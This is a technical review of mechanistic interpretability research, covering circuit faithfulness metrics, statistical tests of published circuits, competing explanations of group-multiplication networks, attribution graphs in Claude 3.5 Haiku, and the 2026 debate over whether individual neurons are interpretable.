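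A circuit's score, which is its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so comparing the averages gives a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues compared averages, and averaging the separate scores gives the IOI circuit a substantially higher result. Scores for single prompts also vary widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

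Different ways of ablating a connection can test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training it. At each position, it outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting it to zero destroys this information, so by this test the circuit needs the connection. Replacing its value with the one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so by this second test the circuit doesn't need it. Three search algorithms, including ACDC, had seemed to get this circuit wrong, but they had searched by swapping in activations from other prompts, while researchers had compared the results with a circuit defined by zero ablation. When the definitions matched and all three algorithms worked on connections,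 each recovered the circuit perfectly.

An indirect object identification (IOI) circuit tested by zero ablation has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while one tested by average ablation does not. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the ablation method is stated. The score also varies with the number of prompts and the order of averaging. These choices don't change the question being asked about the model, so this variation is a weakness of the score.

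Other circuits have the same problem. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), circuits for temporarily ambiguous sentences scored from 0.07 to 3.48, where 1 means that the circuit matches the model.

The MIB benchmark from Mueller and colleagues removes some of this freedom by fixing the metric, the ablation and the altered version of each prompt. It also separates two aims that a single score had mixed. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share k of the model's connections, MIB computes

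CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. A high CPR means that a method finds parts that help with the task. A low CMD means that its circuits behave like the model, including where the model does badly. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 is better than one with 0.7 by the first measure, but by the second they are equally far from the model.

MIB's results support Miller and colleagues' main point. For IOI in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.03 when the search used the same kind of ablation as the test, and 0.29 when it used mean ablation. In a model with a known circuit, mean ablation did slightly better (0.78 compared with 0.73) on a score that measures how well a method ranks the true connections above the others. So at least part of the advantage on GPT-2 came from matching the test. MIB lets researchers compare automatic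 methods, but it doesn't show which ablation is right or score circuits found by hand.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether published circuits meet three standards that a perfect circuit would meet:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. They accepted any probability between 0.4 and 0.6.
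- Independence: after researchers ablate the circuit, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter more than a useless one. To estimate how much a useless connection appears to matter, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the added connections.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
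|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next argument of a Python function) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from very small transformers, and the IOI and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small. Removing about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, or about half of those in the greater-than circuit, would have little effect on faithfulness.

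Failing the equivalence test is less serious, since a circuit that keeps 87% of the model's score will score lower than the model more often than not. Passing the equivalence and independence tests isn't conclusive either, because a circuit passes if the data show no clear difference or relation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

The circuits did much better on easier tests. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Ablating any of the four hand-made circuits also did more damage than ablating the same number of random connections from the rest of the model. However, ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when the ablation used activations from a similar prompt, though not when it used zeros. The damage from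 removing a circuit is therefore, by itself, a poor measure of the circuit's quality.

### Prompts in which both names repeat

A circuit that suppresses the repeated name should fail when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tried such prompts on GPT-2 small but not on the circuit. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on them by adding sentences such as "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives something away.

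| Times "Mary" appears | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the full model on prompts that its supposed algorithm can't handle. This happened because the test ablates every connection outside the circuit. On the original prompts only "John" repeats, so the circuit's duplicate-token heads receive information only from the second "John". The new prompts also repeat "Mary", but the ablation kept information about that repetition from reaching these heads, so the circuit could only turn attention away from "John". In the full model, one S-inhibition head attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the ablated model it attended to "John" more than twice as much.

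Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits with the original method. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections when "Mary" appears twice and 20 when the name appears three times. These circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.77 and 0.78. So Wang and colleagues had found the right heads, and those heads kept their roles on new prompts, but the summary of the algorithm was wrong, or at least incomplete. When both names repeat, the model has two candidates to suppress, and its choice seems to depend partly on their order. It does better when "Mary" comes first, and one previous-token head attends mostly to whichever name came first. Faithfulness scores on the original prompts could not have revealed this, because only one name repeated in those prompts.

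### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 different circuits that computed XOR correctly on their own, and each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. For example, XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". These formulas have different intermediate steps, so they are different explanations of what the neurons compute.

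The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as each algorithm's variables should. They found perfect fits for both algorithms, 159 in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. In a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

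The standard here was lenient, since a circuit only had to give the right output. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would probably reject many of the 85 circuits, because ablating one would often leave another working. But that test can't show which of two interpretations of the same circuit is right, and the 159 fits had already passed intervention tests. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

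Filtering out parts with unstable effects is a partial remedy in language models, and it helped in the contest that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* covers. Filtering makes it clearer where a circuit is, but not what its parts compute. For some purposes, any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour is enough. A problem arises when two explanations agree on every tested input but disagree on the others.

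### The dispute over group multiplication

Three research teams have explained the same kind of network in three different ways. The network receives two permutations, or reorderings, of a five-item list and learns to output the permutation that results from applying one after the other. Mathematicians call this operation group multiplication, and modular addition is another example. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs. Because the network has so few inputs and only one hidden layer, researchers can examine all of its behaviour.

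Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found for modular addition. In their account, the network turns each permutation g into a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. For inputs a and b, the score of a possible answer c is

score(c) = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. If c is correct, the three matrices cancel to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variance in one network's output scores, and discarding the rest did no harm. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly as many as these matrices need.

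Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. In their account, a neuron tests a single fact about the answer, such as whether it moves item 1 to place 5. The answer does this if one permutation moves item 1 to some place and the next moves whatever is in that place to place 5. The neuron receives a number from each permutation, and the two numbers cancel exactly when the places match. A nonzero sum therefore rules out every answer that moves item 1 to place 5. The 25 combinations of item and place together identify the answer.

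Interventions on 128 networks fitted this account. Reversing the signs of both numbers left accuracy at 100%, and reversing only one reduced it to 0%. ReLU discards negative sums, so Stander and colleagues replaced it with the absolute value, and the networks' loss fell. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case of 1 × 1 matrices. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted their own account equally well, and they could not replicate the rest.

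Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account didn't explain how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. The other account allowed many weight values that would give wrong answers. In Wu and colleagues' account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. For five items, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, with at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. This explains why networks in the first study had learned one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another. The common kind needs at least 25 neurons, and the rare kind needs at least 100.

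They tested the explanations by turning them into proofs of accuracy:

1. They build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, they find a lower limit on how far its correct answer outscores every wrong one.
3. They find an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right on that input.

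Suppose the correct answer leads by 10 in the idealised network. If the real network can differ from it by at most 6, the real network's answer is certainly right, but if the difference could be 12, the proof doesn't establish whether it is. A good explanation should also make the proof faster than trying every input. In Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network is so symmetrical that checking it on one input is enough.

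Across 100 networks, trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed 100% accuracy. The proof based on Wu and colleagues' account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average, with nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others. Many of the networks with 0% deviated from the account, so the failed proofs exposed real gaps in it. A proof based on Stander and colleagues' account guaranteed 0% for every network.

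Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that Stander's account can't describe, and the results went in the same direction as before. So passing an intervention test may be weak evidence for an explanation, even though failing one can refute it. With proofs, a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% may only mean that the proof made overly cautious assumptions about whatever the explanation left open.

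### Patching a single direction

An intervention can also mislead when it changes only part of an activation. Researchers often patch an activation along one direction to test whether that direction carries a feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the output may change as if the feature had changed, even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

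In a made-up example, an activation consists of two numbers. The left number depends on the name in the prompt but has no effect on later layers. Changing the right number would strongly affect the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The activation is therefore (1, 0) for John and (−1, 0) for Mary. Patching the whole activation from Mary's prompt into John's changes only the left number, so the output stays the same.

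John's activation has a component of 0.71 along the diagonal direction (1, 1), and Mary's has −0.71. Patching only along this direction, by replacing John's component with Mary's, turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The right-hand number is no longer 0, so the output changes, and the diagonal seems to carry the name. But the patch changed the output through a route that is inactive on ordinary prompts, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. In this example, patching the whole activation or either number alone would expose the mistake, because none of these patches changes the output.

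*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) defends distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains a direction to have the effects a hypothesised variable should have. It argues that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations researchers would want to accept, and that the illusions Makelov's team found in practice resulted from how the team trained and evaluated its directions. Méloux and colleagues think the disagreement is partly about goals, since a direction can be useful for predicting and controlling a model even if it works through a dormant pathway. That is a fair defence of DAS as a tool for control, but it doesn't support claims about how the model normally works.

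MIB includes a test of this kind, for the hypothesis that models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, and 30 + 47 doesn't. If researchers patch the carry from the second sum into the first, the answer should change from 42 to 32. At the best layer and with the best method, such predictions were right 65% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 44% for Gemma 2 2B. Either the models don't always add in this way, or the methods failed to find where they store the carry. Across MIB's tasks, DAS generally did best, and SAE features did no better than the individual numbers in an activation. In the later contest, nonlinear methods did substantially better. But more flexible methods can also more easily find a dormant pathway, so their higher scores need extra checks.

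### Labels in a model with 70 billion parameters

Most of these criticisms are based on studies of small models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tested circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, by examining how it selects the letter of a multiple-choice answer after identifying the right answer. The standard methods still worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that produce the letter.

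Describing these parts was harder. The researchers could reduce the queries and keys of some of them, which they named "correct letter" heads, to far fewer dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. The remaining dimensions seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as third. When the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels, this information about position explained only part of what the heads did.

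MIB tested a similar idea in smaller models, using prompts that moved the answer and labelled the choices with random letters. On easy science questions, patching the position of the answer had the predicted effect in up to 88% of cases for Gemma 2 2B and 84% for Llama 3.1 8B. Position seems to be a large part of the mechanism in those models. However, these results also depend on DAS and don't show what Chinchilla's heads do.

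### Shared errors and additional checks

Hand-made and automatic explanations go wrong in some of the same ways. The IOI prompts contained one repeated name, and ordinary multiple-choice questions use the same few letters, so errors in both analyses appeared only with other prompts. A single text collection can likewise suggest the wrong label for a neuron. The hand-made label "correct letter" is too simple in the same way as GPT-4's label "reflexive pronouns", which fitted the neuron's top examples but not its behaviour on other sentences. The tests can also fail in similar ways. Neuronpedia's fuzzing texts contained marks that gave away the answer, and the ablation in the IOI test removed the information that could have led the circuit to the wrong name.

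Researchers can check a circuit in more ways than a label because a circuit describes more. The label "detects repeated names" can only be used to predict when a head is active. The IOI circuit also specifies which connections carry the information, so Nainani and colleagues could restore connections missing from the circuit and measure how much closer it came to the full model. Researchers can also run completeness tests, which look for parts that an analysis has left out. A list of labels has no equivalent test because it isn't meant to account for a whole behaviour.

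Proofs are the strictest of these checks and the hardest to apply. Wu and colleagues needed an exact mathematical description of the task. Their networks had only one hidden layer, yet their best explanation gave no useful guarantee for about half of them.

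## Circuits built from automatically labelled parts

Most hand-made circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers, which can do different jobs on different texts. SAE features usually have narrower roles, and people don't have to search for them one at a time, so researchers have begun to build circuits out of features, each with a short label. Software finds the features and the connections between them, but in the best-known studies people still wrote or checked most of the labels.

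### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of a small model, Pythia-70M. They write each activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the features' directions, f₁, f₂ and so on are the features' activations, b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. This error accounts for 1–15% of the variance. Because the researchers keep it, the sum is exact, and using it in place of x doesn't change the model's output. The features and the error terms become the nodes of a graph, and a circuit is a small part of that graph.

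Finding a circuit takes four steps:

1. Researchers choose pairs of prompts and a metric. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", the metric is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".
2. They estimate how much the metric would change if each node took its value from the other prompt. As in EAP-IG, the estimate averages slopes over several points.
3. They discard nodes with small effects, then do the same for the connections between the remaining nodes.
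4. People label the remaining features, using the texts that activate each one and the tokens whose probabilities change most when they ablate it.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement. When the nodes were neurons, it took about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison favours features somewhat, because a single error node can contain everything that an SAE missed at one position. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

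The circuit labelled and described in detail was much less complete, with 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21 on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether "athlete" is singular, others detect the clause that follows it and carry this information to the clause's end, and a third group promotes singular or plural verbs. This algorithm is plausible, but the circuit accounts for only about a fifth of the performance it is meant to explain.

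A practical test gives better evidence that the labels were useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier, judged by hand that 55 were unrelated to profession, and ablated those. The table gives accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. An accuracy of 50% on gender means that the classifier's answers predict gender no better than chance.

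| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

People found the unwanted features without needing examples of male nurses or female professors. They could judge the features by reading about them, but they could not judge the neurons this way because almost none were interpretable.

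Marks and colleagues also identified behaviours automatically, by grouping similar predictions, and computed thousands of circuits for them. One group contained predictions that continue a series, such as "4" after "A3 … A". Its circuit combined features for counting up with features that detect the repeated "A" and copy information from the "3". But they had no good way to evaluate so many circuits, and most have no labels.

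### How an attribution graph is built

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model, but not how an MLP layer turns one set of features into another. A transcoder does. It learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, using a large dictionary of sparsely active features. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features take their input at one layer and can add to the output of every later MLP layer. The result for one prompt is an attribution graph, which they build in seven steps:

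1. They replace all the MLP layers with the transcoder. In a model with 18 layers, a version with 10 million features predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.
2. For the prompt under study, they hold the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their original values, and add error nodes for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the model.
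3. They compute the effect of each active feature on each later one.
4. They prune the graph. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.
5. They label the features, using example texts, the tokens each feature promotes, and its connections. They sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.
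6. They group features that play the same part on this prompt. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters when the model is writing an acronym.
7. They change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The third step is simple because, with attention and rescaling held fixed, features affect each other linearly. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t is

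edge = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t),

and the edges into t add up to its total input. Take made-up numbers for a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2.0, a "capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2, and an error node contributes 0.6. The total is 3.8, of which 16% has no explanation. The graph also makes a prediction. If researchers ablate the "Texas" feature, the total should fall to 1.8.

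### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first.

The graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to features that promote "Austin". On a second path, features for the word "capital" activated features that promote capital cities in general, and these also led to "Austin". Another path led directly from Dallas to "Austin".

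Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before running any interventions. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened, the group that promotes capitals hardly changed, and Haiku answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This swap is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento.

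Some agreement between a graph and an intervention isn't evidence for the graph, because the researchers hold features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer match the graph by construction. They also usually change whole groups of features and choose the layer with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer. In a broader check on single features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later and much worse many layers later.

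### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those cover a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt.

One reason is the error nodes, which have no label and no inputs. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. Unusual text makes this worse. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request. SAE circuits have the same weakness. Even one SAE leaves out much of what a model uses, and Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that circuits need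 SAEs at several layers, which can make the loss worse.

The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular words. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not why a head attended to it, which earlier work on induction heads had explained. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

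Cross-layer features can also make a computation look simpler than it is. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path through seven features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other, which may be how the original model works.

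Several groups have rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe on Neuronpedia. *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, reports that experts still take hours to read a graph, and presents a system of language models that reads the graphs automatically.

### A wrong label in an addition graph

Given the prompt "36+59=", Haiku computes the approximate size of the sum and its last digit on separate paths. One feature on the last-digit path is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled features like this one "the sum ends in 5", based on the example texts alone. The mistake is easy to make because the sum does end in 5 in every such example.

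With the wrong label, a reader of the graph would wrongly conclude that the model has a general representation of sums ending in 5 and computes it in one step. The feature isn't active on 27 + 48, which also ends in 5. A feature that only adds up signals from the two numbers also can't detect a sum in one step. If it is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two sums combine the same four signals differently. The model therefore needs features for particular pairs of digits first, and the wrong label hides that stage.

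Suppressing the feature on the original prompt wouldn't expose the error, since both labels predict damage to the last digit. Ameisen and colleagues could correct the label because they measured the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They expect labelling errors to be worse for features such as one about refusing requests, where no complete list of inputs exists.

Grouping features can hide similar errors. Twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" had no active feature in common, but each prompt's graph might contain a group labelled "say 'during'". Someone who compared only the labels could conclude that all twelve used the same mechanism.

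### Neurons as the parts of a circuit

Using features instead of neurons requires a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which introduces its own errors. SAEs with partly random weights also scored nearly as well as trained ones on several tests, which gave researchers another reason to ask how much SAE features improve on neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the earlier comparison had used the wrong neurons. Marks and colleagues had counted each number in a layer's output as a neuron. In an MLP layer, each of these numbers is a sum over all the layer's actual neurons, so there is little reason to expect it to have one meaning. Arora and colleagues used the actual neurons' activations before the layer sums them, which made circuits about 100 times smaller on the same kinds of sentence in Llama 3.1 8B.

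A different way of estimating effects, called RelP, closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features. RelP treats each nonlinear step in the model as a fixed multiplication for a given prompt, then computes every neuron's effect in a single backward pass. With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the model's performance on the task. These final tests used the original model, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. The connections between neurons were less sparse, and a circuit built from the 1,000 most important neurons needed about 100,000 edges to exceed a faithfulness of 0.8.

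Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with neurons and found the transcoders substantially better, for example at giving short paths through a graph. But they kept only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold. Arora and colleagues object that nobody had tried the simplest comparison, which is to replace the transcoder features with neurons and keep the rest of the method the same.

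Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using Choi and colleagues' automatic descriptions of its neurons as labels. Arora and colleagues' method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups like those in Haiku. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. One neuron in layer 23 was labelled "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", and steering it could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

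This is the most direct combination of the two approaches so far, but it depended on human choices. The researchers already knew from work on Haiku which groups to look for, and they left 234 neurons out of their explanation. Some labels would have been little help without that knowledge. For example, a neuron in the Dallas group had a label mainly about Houston, and one that promotes "Austin" had a label about words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues call for better descriptions and better ways of grouping neurons.

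### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, took the argument much further in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons can be understood directly, in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that researchers have misread the classic evidence for superposition. He helped produce that evidence as a co-author of *Zoom In*, and he started the OpenAI project that explained GPT-2's neurons. Goodfire sells interpretability services, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that models are easy to understand. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

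He says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Olah and colleagues had ruled out a subtle shared property in 2020. A shared shape could explain why the neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, but it is less clear how it explains the response to cat legs, or the fur in images optimised for the neuron.

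In a second classic example, a circuit seemed to spread the signal from a clean car detector over several dog neurons in the next layer. The 2020 interpretation was that the network stored the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds, but these didn't combine unrelated things. This is good evidence that a network of this kind doesn't need superposition, but weaker evidence about the original network, because the architecture had changed.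 For evidence about the original, Cammarata relies on retraining the old architecture and watching its least legible neurons develop. He reports that they grew into neighbouring concepts.

He calls this pattern recursive generalisation. One language model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic, though each step follows from the last.

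For language models, the main evidence is Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90% of sides had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In OpenAI's 2023 project, only 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The difference is partly due to definitions, because an offshoot can count as part of the same job in the audit. Cammarata says the figures depend on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes.

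### Measurements from Goodfire and others

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. He objects that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

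Three weeks later, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), with Cammarata as a co-author. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP layers into groups of neurons called experts and uses a router to choose a few experts for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also traced what activates each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant mode, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

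AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions. A language model given a description could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because even a description that is too broad seldom matches random texts. A better result came from replacing a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones, much like Bills and colleagues' ablation score. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron, which is causal evidence, but only for strong activations.

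The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, tests whether the sparsity result holds beyond one model. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token if its loss may rise by 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons went up:

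| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B, 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure also left out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The post also reports that in two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. Some of the apparent clarity may therefore come from the sorting rather than the neurons. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

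These numbers are consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons. A circuit has to explain only one preference, such as "is" over "are", while the post counts what a model needs to predict ordinary text almost as well as before.

Other researchers have partly supported Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One Llama neuron is active on two prompts that look unrelated, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. The neuron's automatic label from Choi and colleagues doesn't mention the name.

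Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests as a compromise that the residual stream uses something like superposition and the neurons do not. The stream needs compression more, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This fits the usual design, in which an MLP layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons without refuting superposition in general.

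### What the dispute means for labels and for hand analysis

If neurons are good units, automatic labelling takes less work and is more direct, because nobody has to train a dictionary and no error nodes separate the labelled parts from the real model. But the usual labels would need to change. The "John" neuron is easy to understand from its output but confusing from its inputs, so an explainer needs both. It also needs to treat positive and negative activations separately and give more weight to strong activations, which have most of the effect. In mixture-of-experts models, a fair test would use texts that the router sends to the neuron's expert, including some that nearly match the label.

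testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that researchers want interpretability partly in order to foresee harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Labels that work on typical text may not be enough for that. Early practical results are moderately good. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by their inputs and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they were about as good as trained methods.

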